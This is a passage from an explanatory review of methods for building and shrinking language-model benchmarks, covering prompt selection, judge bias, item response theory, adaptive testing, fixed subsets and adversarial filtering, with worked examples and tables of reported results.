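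The two sets differed much more in how they ordered the models. The percentages imply that all 39 pairs separated by the selected prompts were in the same order as on Arena, while 9 of the 34 pairs separated by the random prompts were in the opposite order. So the random set's main fault was that its confident separations often contradicted Arena's voters, not that it failed to separate models. The random sets showed the same fault in the Arena test, with Brier scores of 0.215 and 0.162. The first is not much better than the score from answering 50% every time.

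This is good evidence that the whole pipeline brings a benchmark closer to Arena's ranking. It is weaker evidence for the seven qualities, because the conditions were not fully equal. The selected prompts had been cleaned, sampled evenly across topics and scored, while the paper describes the random prompts only as a random selection from WildChat. If that selection included non-English prompts, it may partly have measured how well models handle other languages, which a ranking from English votes wouldn't reflect. A random draw from the cleaned pool would have isolated the effect of the scores. The comparison also used only one random WildChat set, and the two random Arena sets differed by almost 9 points in confidence agreement.

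GPT-4-Turbo doesn't seem essential for scoring the prompts. When Llama-3-70B scored them instead, for about $45, the resulting benchmark reached 86.0% confidence agreement on ten models, compared with 88.4% for Arena-Hard-Auto and 56% to 58% for randomly chosen sets of prompts.

### Arena's voters as the standard

Arena's votes are the ground truth for all of these agreement figures. That makes sense for a developer who wants a cheap forecast of a model's Arena rank, and Arena presents the benchmark as a way to get one. For other purposes, the votes of people who visit one website may be the wrong standard.

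The reference can also change with the prompts. The paper's abstract reports 98.6% agreement with human preferences, well above the 90.9% in the main comparison. The higher figure uses only votes on Arena's "Hard Prompts" as the reference. *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (LMSYS, 2024) defines this category by criteria such as domain knowledge, complexity and problem-solving. The 98.6% therefore measures how well the model judge and the voters agree on technical prompts, not on the requests that both filters removed.

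Removing those requests can change a model's ranking substantially. LMSYS found that voters rated Llama-3-8B-Instruct about level with GPT-4-0314 on all English prompts, but it fell sharply when only hard prompts counted. On Arena-Hard-Auto, its win rate against GPT-4-0314 is 20.6%.

Voters may also reward the wrong things. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) cites Wu and Aji's finding that Arena-style ratings give too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared scores for eight leading models. Arena-Hard-Auto's scores correlated at 0.81 with Arena's, but only at 0.51 with LiveBench's and 0.40 with those of HELM, two collections of tests that mostly have fixed answers. Agreement with Arena is therefore no substitute for checking whether answers are right, though these correlations don't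 show which ranking is better.

High agreement is also harder to reach when models are close in ability. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 100 random English prompts and 20 strong models from Arena. Most of the judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.67 to 0.78 with the voters' ranking, and one judge's interval ran from 0.29 to 0.92. This isn't a direct retest, because the prompts weren't from Arena-Hard, but it suggests that the 2024 figures were high partly because the models ranged widely, from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo.

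### What the model judge adds

Changing the judge affected the ranking about as much as changing the prompts. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus lowered Arena-Hard-Auto's confidence agreement from 90.9% to 66.7%. Arena reports that Claude 3 Opus was more lenient about mistakes in code and mathematics and generally gave Claude models higher scores. GPT-4-Turbo had a milder bias, placing OpenAI's models 0.6 places higher on average than human voters did and Anthropic's 0.8 places lower. Combining its judgments with Gemini 1.5 Pro's raised agreement slightly, to 91.5%.

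Judges also respond to presentation. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to answer in as much detail as possible raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. Li and colleagues therefore added "style control", which estimates how much answer length, headings, bold text and lists affect the verdicts, and removes their effect from the scores. With style control, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the ordinary ones 41.7. The correction covers only the features it measures, so a confident or polite tone can still sway the judge.

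Feuer and colleagues tested some of these other features by altering one model's answers and judging them again with GPT-4o-mini. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by only 13%, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. A judge that penalises tone so much more than factual errors will probably rank models partly on tone, whichever prompts the benchmark uses.

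Feuer and colleagues also report that replacing Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts with questions from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians barely changed the ranking. This seems to conflict with the random-prompt tests, in which the choice of prompts mattered a lot. This may be because the forum questions are still substantial, whereas a random sample of chats includes greetings and fragments. If so, builders could get much the same ranking without favouring technical requests so heavily. But Feuer and colleagues mostly tested variants of one small Llama model, so this needs checking on a wider range of models.

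The second version of the benchmark focuses more on technical requests. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reports that the 500 prompts in the "hard" part of Arena-Hard v2.0 consist of 253 on coding and 247 on mathematics. The baseline is now o3-mini, a stronger model than GPT-4-0314. The official judge is Gemini 2.5 with style control, and GPT-4.1 is the alternative.

Yorke tested how repeatable the verdicts are by having GPT-4.1 compare fixed answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini. On a second run of the same comparison, 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a loss and a tie, but most of these changes cancelled out and the overall score moved by about one point. Three identical runs still placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th among 28 models, because several rivals were within about two points of it. In a separate test, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge changed the outcome on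 38.3% of prompts but moved the overall score by only 0.18 points. The overall score is therefore much more dependable than any single verdict, and a developer who wants to know which requests a model handles badly should run the judge several times.

### Searching for topics with AutoBencher

BenchBuilder selects from existing prompts without using models' answers. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) instead has a language model write new questions and uses other models' answers to choose which topics to keep.

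The builders start with a broad domain, such as history. GPT-4 proposes five topics and writes 50 questions on each, using Wikipedia articles so that the questions can cover facts it might get wrong without them. A filtering model (one whose answers determine what the benchmark keeps) then answers the questions without the articles. GPT-4 receives that model's accuracy on each topic and proposes five more topics that should be harder. After eight rounds, all the models under test answer the questions, and a formula picks the best topic. GPT-4 then writes a larger set of questions on that topic. For mathematics, it writes Python code to compute the answers. A full run costs about $15.

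Let $v_c$ be the list of all the models' accuracies on topic $c$. The formula combines three quantities:

$$\text{difficulty} = 1 - \max(v_c)$$

$$\text{separability} = \text{mean}\left(|v_c - \text{mean}(v_c)|\right)$$

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rank correlation}(\hat{v}_c, v_c)$$

Difficulty is the error rate of the best model. The paper defines separability as the average distance of a model's accuracy from the group's mean. BenchBuilder uses a share of model pairs instead, so "spread" is a clearer name for this measure. To measure novelty, a regression predicts each model's accuracy on the topic ($\hat{v}_c$) from its scores on older benchmarks. Novelty is high when the predicted and actual rankings differ.

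AutoBencher picks the topic with the largest value of novelty + difficulty + 10 × spread. Suppose four models score 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% on a topic. Difficulty is 0.2, and the spread of 0.1 adds 1.0 after weighting. If older benchmarks predict the models' ranking perfectly, novelty is 0 and the total is 1.2. If their prediction is uncorrelated with the actual ranking, novelty is 1 and the total is 2.2.

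Li, Kaiyom and colleagues compared the resulting question sets with existing ones, such as MMLU's history questions:

| Domain | Novelty, existing → new | Spread, existing → new | Difficulty, existing → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 → 0.39 | 0.031 → 0.042 | 0.103 → 0.440 |
| Economics | 0.13 → 0.43 | 0.011 → 0.026 | 0.056 → 0.321 |
| Science | 0.22 → 0.39 | 0.020 → 0.031 | 0.400 → 0.475 |
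| Multilingual | 0.24 → 0.57 | 0.043 → 0.047 | 0.606 → 0.113 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 → 0.84 | 0.178 → 0.122 | 0.386 → 0.514 |

The paper's text reports improvements in every domain, but its figures show that the multilingual questions became much easier and that the models' scores were less spread out on the mathematics questions. Novelty did rise in every domain. For example, on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, Gemini Pro came 16th after averaging 6th on the existing economics tests, while OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd.

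Whether such a reversal is useful depends on what the builders want. BenchBuilder's measures count disagreement with the reference ranking as an error, while AutoBencher's formula rewards disagreement with older benchmarks. The Fordism result could help a developer find a gap in a model's knowledge, but it would be a poor basis for choosing a model to do economics, because the search picked that topic partly for its unusual ranking.

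The formula can also score a broken test as highly as one that produces a surprising result. If the answer key were nonsense, every model would do badly and their ranking would be almost random. Difficulty and novelty would then both be near 1, for a total of about 2, compared with roughly 1.25 for the new history set. AutoBencher therefore depends on its source material to keep the questions sound. Human checkers found an error rate of about 5%, rising to 7.2% in science.

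A separate rule, meant to keep the topics important, requires the Wikipedia article on a knowledge question's topic to have at least 500,000 views. Crowd workers rated the questions roughly as important as MMLU's. But page views measure what people read about, which may differ from what they ask a model to do.

### Selecting individual items with SSP-Bench

AutoBencher evaluates each topic as a whole, so every question in the selected set has the same difficulty score. It also guides its search with only one filtering model. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) criticise both choices and select individual items instead. Their benchmark tests whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones, avoid false statements and protect private data.

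For most of these tests, a language model writes candidate items from outside sources such as Wikipedia or a database of AI incidents. Three small models try the items, and their results steer later rounds away from items that are too easy. A second group of models then answers all the candidates. If a fraction $p$ of these models succeeds on an item, its difficulty is $1-p$ and its separability is $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the models succeed. The selection gives separability the largest weight, 5.0, and also favours items whose wording differs from the rest of the set and from older benchmarks. The final rankings come from a third group of models that took no part in selection, so no ranked model is penalised for mistakes it made during selection.

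Deniz and colleagues also ran the comparison that was missing for BenchBuilder, by drawing random sets from the same pool of checked candidates. They measured the share of model pairs whose scores differed by more than one percentage point:

| Selection | Harmful requests | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.2% | 82.2% |
| Difficulty only | 93.2% | 85.9% |
| Full formula | 94.2% | 85.9% |

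Selection helped, but the random sets already did well, perhaps because the builders had removed bad and very easy items before sampling. This fits the suspicion that cleaning accounts for a good part of BenchBuilder's advantage, though the tasks are too different to be sure. Selecting for difficulty alone produced almost all of the gain, so the heavy weight on separability seems to have added little.

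A one-point gap is a lenient threshold for counting two models as different. The set of harmful requests has 1,768 items, so a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±1.9 points, and many pairs that count as different could switch order with a new sample of prompts. To check this, Deniz and colleagues generated each benchmark three times. The rankings were similar, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.93 for harmful requests and 0.74 for false statements.

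The safety scores need more caution. In the main results, Gemma-3-27B responded safely to 85.5% of the harmful requests and ranked 8th of 14 models. In a later table that compares two model judges, it scored 13.5% under what should be the same judge and ranked last of 20. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is hard to rely on its finding that safety rankings on older benchmarks had almost no correlation with rankings on the new one.

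## Finding the questions that separate models, and what a smaller set loses

SSP-Bench favours items that about half of a group of models solve. But an item can split the group in half without showing which half is better. Educational testers have statistics for finding items that separate stronger test-takers from weaker ones, and benchmark builders now use them to shrink benchmarks from thousands of items to a few hundred or fewer. The smaller sets often rank models well, but many poorly measure how much of a domain a model can handle.

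### Two simple item statistics

The simplest statistic is the share of models that solve an item. The item–total correlation also takes into account which models they are. To compute it, a builder gives each model a 1 or a 0 for the item and correlates these marks with the models' total scores. Suppose six models have total scores of 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%:

| Item | Total scores of the models that solve it | Share of models | Item–total correlation |
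|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60%, 70%, 80% | 50% | 0.88 |
| Y | 40%, 50%, 80% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Z | 30%, 40%, 50% | 50% | −0.88 |

SSP-Bench's separability formula, $p(1-p)$, gives all three items the same value. But X separates strong models from weak ones, Y barely does, and Z ranks the weak ones above the strong ones.

A negative correlation suggests that something is wrong with the item or that it measures something different from the rest of the test. The most obvious explanation is a wrong answer key, which marks correct answers wrong. Ambiguous wording can have the same effect. But the correlation can also reflect a real difference between models. Stronger models may refuse a harmless request that weaker ones answer, and deleting that item would hide a real fault in the stronger models. Someone should read the item before removing it.

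Negative correlations also arise by chance when there are few models. With 18 models, an item unrelated to ability will have a correlation below −0.2 about one time in five.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) estimates the ability of the models and the properties of the items together. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model solves an item is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

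Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and $a$ is the item's discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The larger $a$ is, the faster that chance changes as ability moves away from this point. If $a$ is 2, a model one unit above the item's difficulty solves it 88% of the time and a model one unit below solves it 12% of the time. If $a$ is 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%.

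To fit the model, software takes a table of which language models solved which items and looks for the values that best explain it. Some versions add a floor for lucky guesses, which *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) sets at one in four for a question with four options. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, require $a$ to be positive, so an item like Z can only get a value near zero. They found that many of their low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

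The formula also shows how much an item helps to pin down a model's ability. This quantity is the item's information:

$$I = a^2P(1-P)$$

At $\theta = b$, $P(1-P)$ is 0.25. An item with $a = 2$ then gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, and one with $a = 0.5$ gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so it takes sixteen of the second to equal one of the first. This advantage disappears when the item is far too hard or too easy for the model:

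| Discrimination | Difficulty equals ability | Difficulty 2 units above | Difficulty 3 units above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = 2$ | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| $a = 0.5$ | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

A highly discriminating item separates models only within a narrow range of ability. Three units away from that range, a less discriminating item is more useful. Whether an item is good therefore depends on which models someone wants to test.

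The standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so sixteen items with information of 1.0 each give a standard error of 0.25. But *Enough is enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that information adds up only if nothing but ability links a model's results on different items. Real items share topics and formats, so each extra one adds less than the formula implies.

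Whole benchmarks also differ in how informative their items are. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the items in BoolQ (yes/no questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) had similar difficulties and each gave little information. The items in ARC Challenge (school science questions) were more varied and gave substantially more information.

### Comparing two models on the same items

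A model that scores 50% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so its 95% confidence interval is about ±4.4 points. If one model scores 52% and another 48% on separate sets of 500 items, the interval around the 4-point gap is about ±6.2 points, so the lead could easily be noise.

Now suppose that both models answer the same 500 items and get different results on only 100 of them. The first model alone solves 60 of these, and the second alone solves 40. The gap is still 4 points, but its interval shrinks to about ±3.9, just narrow enough to establish the lead, because an easy set of items now raises both scores. If the models' results had been independent, they would have differed on about half the items, and using the same items for both wouldn't have narrowed the interval.

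The 400 items on which the models agree add nothing to the gap. A tester who knew in advance to use only the other 100 would see scores of 60% and 40%, a 20-point lead with an interval of about ±19 points. The tester would reach the same conclusion with a fifth of the items, but neither score would be a useful estimate of what the models can do.

Nobody knows in advance which items two new models will disagree on, so benchmark builders have to guess from the results of earlier models. The methods below are different ways of making that guess.

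### Choosing different items for each model

Hofmann and colleagues' method, Fluid Benchmarking, works like the computerized adaptive tests that some schools and universities give. Every model starts with the same item. After each answer, the software re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item that gives the most information at that level. A right answer generally leads to a harder item and a wrong answer to an easier one. The test ends after a set number of items.

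The experiment used models that were still being trained, because developers want frequent, cheap scores during training. Hofmann and colleagues first fitted item parameters for six benchmarks, including MMLU and ARC Challenge, to the results of 102 other models. They then tested six models, each saved at between 61 and 94 points in its training. To see which part of the method mattered, they also tried random items scored by plain accuracy and random items scored by IRT:

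| Items | Rank error: random, accuracy | Rank error: random, IRT | Rank error: Fluid | Fluctuation: random, accuracy | Fluctuation: random, IRT | Fluctuation: Fluid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Rank error is the difference between the rank one benchmark predicts for a model and the model's actual rank on another benchmark of the same ability. Fluctuation is how much the score jumps between one saved version of a model and the next, relative to the overall change during training. Lower values are better for both measures.

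IRT scoring produced most of the improvement in rank error, and by 500 items the choice of items had almost no effect on rank error. Adaptive selection had a much larger effect on fluctuation, halving it even at 500 items. It also selected fewer faulty questions, with an average of 0.01 known mislabelled items in a 100-item MMLU test, compared with 0.75 in a random test of the same length.

The method can also keep a benchmark useful for longer. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items stayed about the same, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising.

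The drawback is that the result, a position on an ability scale based on different questions for each model, doesn't show what share of the domain a model can handle. Finding that share requires going back to the full set of questions.

### Fixing one smaller set for everyone

A fixed subset is simpler to use, because every model answers the same questions and a tester doesn't need IRT software. Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, made one by removing items of little use for comparing models. After some initial cleaning, they applied three filters:

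- **Easy items.** They dropped an item if seven leading open models all answered it correctly with more than 80% confidence, but kept a random 10% of such items.
- **Leaked items.** They dropped an item if all the models could pick the right option, again with more than 80% confidence, without seeing the question. This suggests that the item was in their training data.
- **Near-duplicates.** They grouped items with very similar meanings and removed a random half of each group.

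| Benchmark | Items before | Items after | Cut | Rank correlation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 3,530 | 1,097 | 69% | 0.951 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 8,000 | 43% | 0.978 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 802 | 34% | 0.965 |

The rank correlation is Kendall's tau across 29 models. A value of 0.951 means that about 2% of model pairs changed order. This is a good result for ARC but less impressive for MMLU, because 8,000 random questions would probably have kept nearly the same order.

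Gupta and colleagues also take the lower scores on the filtered sets as a sign that the benchmarks aren't yet saturated. On ARC, for example, Qwen2-72B fell from 93.9% to 83.0%. But the filter lowers scores by design. Judging by the percentages, the model got about 215 items wrong on the full benchmark and about 186 wrong on the filtered one, so the filter mostly removed items the model had answered correctly and provided no new evidence about what it can't do.

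Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, keep as little as 5% of a benchmark and try to predict the full score from it. Their method adds items one at a time, preferring those whose results are closely related to models' total scores but not to the results on items already chosen. A regression then predicts a new model's total score from its answers to the chosen items. On benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, this usually gave smaller errors and better rankings than earlier methods, as long as results from about 30 models were available. The method chose mostly items of medium difficulty, so the regression has to make up for the missing information about easy and hard items.

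#### Selecting without any model's results

A new benchmark has no earlier results to learn from. *Scales++* (2025) reports that IRT-based selection couldn't be applied to Humanity's Last Exam, for example. Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Coresets Before Score Sets*, instead choose items using only their text, including the answer key. (A coreset is a small subset that stands in for the full collection.) An embedding model, as in BenchBuilder, measures how similar the items are, and the software looks for the set $A$ that maximises

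$$f(A) = \sum_{i} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity between items $i$ and $j$. Every item in the pool counts according to how closely its nearest selected item resembles it, so the best set has something similar to almost everything. The software builds the set by repeatedly adding whichever item raises the total most.

Yao and colleagues tried this on 61,498 prompts from 35 benchmarks, using the results of 18 leading models to check the outcome. They measured how far the estimated scores were from the full ones, as a percentage of the full score. These are the errors for sets of 200 prompts:

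| How the prompts were chosen | Error in the overall score | Average error by type of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of text | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| At random | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Highest item–total correlation | 37.1% | 46.9% |
| Hardest | 67.8% | 68.4% |

The two methods that rank items by a statistic did far worse than random selection. They tended to take most of their prompts from a single benchmark, because neither rewards variety. Choosing the hardest items also gives every model a low score by construction. The experiment measured errors in the scores, so it shows that a set of "good" items can badly misrepresent the level of models' scores, but not that the statistics are useless for ranking models.

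The method still relies on some model results, which Yao and colleagues used to tune one of its settings. Questions with similar wording can differ in difficulty, so a set chosen by wording can miss the pool's mix of easy and hard items.

#### Smaller safety tests

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies both approaches to six safety benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models on each. An item's "difficulty" here reflects how often models respond unsafely to it. The adaptive version follows Fluid Benchmarking. For the fixed version, one method adds the item that most reduces uncertainty in the training models' ability estimates, and a variant takes equal numbers of items from four bands of difficulty.

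They checked the resulting rankings on 10 models not used in the selection, and repeated this with 70 to 100 different splits. Adaptive tests needed at least 80% fewer items to reach a rank correlation above 0.90 with the full benchmark, wherever that level was attainable. The largest reduction was 99.9%, on AIR-Bench 2024. For fixed subsets, the reduction ranged from 80% to 99.8%.

Spagliardi and colleagues also report that IRT separates models whose raw safety scores are bunched near the maximum. On a set of 1,000 prompts from Anthropic, 67 of the 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The ability scale mostly magnifies differences that were already visible in the raw scores. For example, two models that scored 95.7% and 99.9% differ by almost five units of ability, but they were already easy to tell apart because one gave about 43 unsafe responses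 and the other gave 1.

### Does careful selection beat a random sample?

The rank correlation between a small benchmark and the full one can be high even if the small one can't separate models with similar scores. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) therefore asked how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for a small one to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. They used up to 470 models and compared several selection methods with random sampling.

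With 10 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, no selection method could reliably order models that were 3.5 points apart. For models 2 points apart, even the best method was right no more than 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. With 500 items, many methods ordered such pairs correctly more than 90% of the time, and so did random sampling. Careful selection clearly beat random sampling only on very small tests, and random sampling was competitive from about 250 items.

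Developers often want to compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of pairs were unlikely to keep their order on a 25-item test. Someone choosing between two such models would do better to run more items than to look for a better set of 25.

*Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) tested two versions of choosing items by their information, and neither consistently beat random selection at recovering the full ranking at any subset size. The paper had results from only 12 models, so its estimates of the items' properties were probably rough.

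### Predicting the scores of stronger models

Item statistics describe how a particular group of models did on an item. If newer models all solve it, it no longer separates them, although the item hasn't changed. Estimates from a small group are also unstable. When Yao and colleagues fitted an IRT-type model to different subsets of their 18 language models, the resulting measures of item similarity had correlations between 0.30 and 0.92, depending on the benchmark.

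Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from 50 items, on 19 benchmarks with at least 84 models each. In one set of trials, they learned from a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they learned from the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%, as someone testing a new leading model would have to. The average errors, in percentage points, include:

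| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random items | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 random items, with a regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, with a regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Clustering combined with IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average corrected by predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Average of 100 random items | 3.3 | 3.1 |

Even with randomly chosen items, a regression cut the error of the plain average by more than a third when the new models resembled the old ones. When the new models were stronger, it nearly tripled the error, and adding items barely helped. With 200 items, its error was still 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. The regression had been fitted to weaker models, and the same patterns of answers predicted different scores among stronger ones.

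The corrected average performed better. It predicts the new model's result on every unanswered item, then uses the 50 real answers to estimate how far off those predictions are. This keeps bad predictions from biasing the estimate. For stronger models, however, a random sample of 100 items gave a smaller error than any method did with 50.

Bowyer and colleagues also found that a correction of this type worked best for predicting the scores of stronger models. They advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the models used to build them, because such a model may pass or fail every item in the subset. Fluid Benchmarking has a related problem. The fit gives the same maximum difficulty to every item that none of the 102 models solved. A better model quickly reaches those items, and their fitted difficulties don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend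 refitting the item parameters regularly.

A small set is therefore safest for tasks such as comparing versions of a model during training. It is riskiest when a new model is well ahead of the others, which is also when people most want to know the score.

### What a single ability scale hides

The two-parameter IRT model assumes that a language model with more ability than another has a better chance on every item, but real models have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,348 models on the 5,761 items of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two models based on Llama-3-70B differed by only seven correct answers in total, but one was better at putting adjectives in the right order and the other at working out the order of three objects from clues.

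To map such differences, Luo and colleagues used a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places models and items as points in the same two-dimensional space:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i \rVert$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the overall performance of model $m$, $\beta_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and the last term is the distance between the model's position $z_m$ and the item's position $w_i$. A model does better on items close to it than its overall performance would suggest.

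The map showed some differences that have little to do with reasoning. In one task, models judge whether a set of directions leads back to the starting point. The items formed two groups, 145 whose correct answer was "No" and 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". So some models did better when the answer was "No" and others when it was "Yes", perhaps because they tended to give that answer. In another task, two versions of Mistral 7B got 109 and 113 of 250 items right. The first was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the second about 35 points better when it was C.

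These answer preferences can have a large effect on rankings. Luo and colleagues picked out two models whose totals differed by 14 correct answers. Removing the estimated effect of these preferences from the two models' scores moved them hundreds of places in opposite directions. This is a selected example, and with 1,348 models ranked, a small change in score can move a model many places. But it shows that a subset with an unusual share of "Yes" answers could favour one model over another for no good reason, and a builder who selects items by a single discrimination figure wouldn't notice.

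An item's discrimination also varies between languages. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used just over 100 language models to fit IRT models separately to each language version of two benchmarks. They measured how similarly the items ranked in different languages, where 1 is perfect agreement. For school mathematics problems in 11 languages, agreement was 0.53 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. For translated MMLU questions, it ranged from 0.42 to 0.64 for difficulty and from 0.13 to 0.32 for discrimination, depending on the subject.

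Estimates of discrimination are usually noisier than estimates of difficulty, which could explain part of the gap. But when Dhar and colleagues split the models into two groups and refitted the items within one language, the two groups' results agreed strongly. Translation itself therefore seems to matter, and an item that separates models well in English may separate them poorly in Swahili.

Using discrimination to select items also made the MMLU subsets worse at reproducing the full ranking of models. Dhar and colleagues kept the half of the items with the most information and ranked models that hadn't been used in the fit. The median correlation with the full ranking was 0.93 when they used only the difficulty estimates from the two-parameter model, and 0.83 when they also used discrimination. These subsets had only about 33 items each, so the drop might be smaller with a larger pool.

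### Items that every model passes or fails

An item that every model passes or every model fails can't affect their ranking. Spagliardi and colleagues discard any item whose variance across models, $p(1-p)$, is 0.01 or less. With 77 models, this removes only the items on which all of them had the same result, because a single exception gives a variance of 0.013. Nothing is lost if the scores are used only to rank models (a norm-referenced reading). In a criterion-referenced reading, these items have to count because they are part of the domain.

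Suppose a safety test has 1,000 harmful requests. Every model refuses 700 of them, every model complies with 100, and the remaining 200 divide the models. One model refuses 150 of those 200 and another refuses 100:

| | First model refuses | Second model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 requests | 85% | 80% |
| The 200 that divide the models | 75% | 50% |

The models rank in the same order on both sets. But the smaller set makes the second model look much less safe than it is across the full test. It also leaves out the 100 requests that get past every model's safeguards. If those requests share a method of attack, they may be the most important finding in the test, yet a selection method judged only by its rankings would discard them.

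The largest reductions in prompts leave very little coverage. AIR-Bench 2024 has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories of risk, so cutting 99.9% of them leaves about six prompts per model. Six prompts may be enough to rank the models roughly, but they cover at most six categories. Choosing prompts from every level of difficulty doesn't solve this, since equally difficult prompts can concern completely different harms.

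Capability tests lose coverage too. SMART filtering removed 73% of MMLU's questions on high-school government and politics and 67% of those on high-school psychology, but only 4% of those on abstract algebra. Relative to government and politics, abstract algebra now has about 3.6 times its original weight. This shift might suit someone who wants to separate strong models, but it is a side effect of the filtering rather than a deliberate choice about which subjects matter more.

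Builders can still use the items they remove. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, for example, takes up to 100 items that the three best earlier models all solved in each subject area. It then has the transcripts of models' correct answers judged, so these items can still provide evidence when the models' scores no longer differ.

To recover the score level of the full benchmark, a builder can record how many items each filter removed and keep a random sample of them. SMART filtering keeps 10% of the easy items, so an analyst can give each of these ten times the normal weight, which roughly restores the easy items' share of the score. The sampled items also test the assumption that a new model will pass everything that older models passed.

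In the safety example, a 10% sample of the 700 requests that every earlier model refused would contain 70. If a new model refuses all 70, a tester can be about 95% confident that it would comply with no more than 28 of the 700. That is a useful check on an overall score, but 28 successful attacks could still be far too many for a model about to be released.

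## Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

SMART filtering kept a tenth of the easy items. Many benchmark builders are stricter and keep a question only if current models fail it, mostly because of saturation. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped GPQA-Diamond from its overall index in September 2026 because the leading models had saturated it. A benchmark of questions that the best models get wrong leaves room for scores to rise, at least for a while.

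Benchmark builders can run models on an existing pool of questions and remove the ones they answer correctly, have people write questions while a live model tries to answer them, or test submitted questions on models before human reviewers see them.

### Filtering an existing pool with AFLite

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) removes questions that a simple classifier can answer by picking up patterns from the rest of the dataset. It first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), which introduced a test of common sense. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studied it in more detail.

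Their main example is SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the second sentences and left clues to the answer in their wording. RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, got 72.0% right after training on the second sentences alone, compared with about a third for guessing.

AFLite works as follows:

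1. The builders train a language model on a small part of the dataset, then set that part aside. They used 10% of SNLI's training items. For WinoGrande, they used 6,000 of 53,000 items.
2. This model converts each remaining item into a list of numbers.
3. The software splits the items at random into two parts. It trains a simple linear classifier on one part and records the classifier's answers on the other. It repeats this with many random splits.
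4. Each item gets a predictability score, the share of the recorded answers to it that were right.
5. The software removes the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they reach a minimum score.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 on what remains. It stops when too few items reach the minimum score or the dataset has shrunk to a target size.

Suppose an item falls in the second part in 40 of the splits, and the classifier answers it correctly 36 times. Its predictability score is 36/40, or 0.9. The classifier never trained on that item in those splits, so it must have predicted the answer from patterns it learned on other items.

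The repetition matters because each removal changes which patterns are left. When Le Bras and colleagues removed the same number of items in a single pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%. After the full procedure, it scored 62.6%:

| | Whole dataset | Random subset | AFLite subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
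| RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
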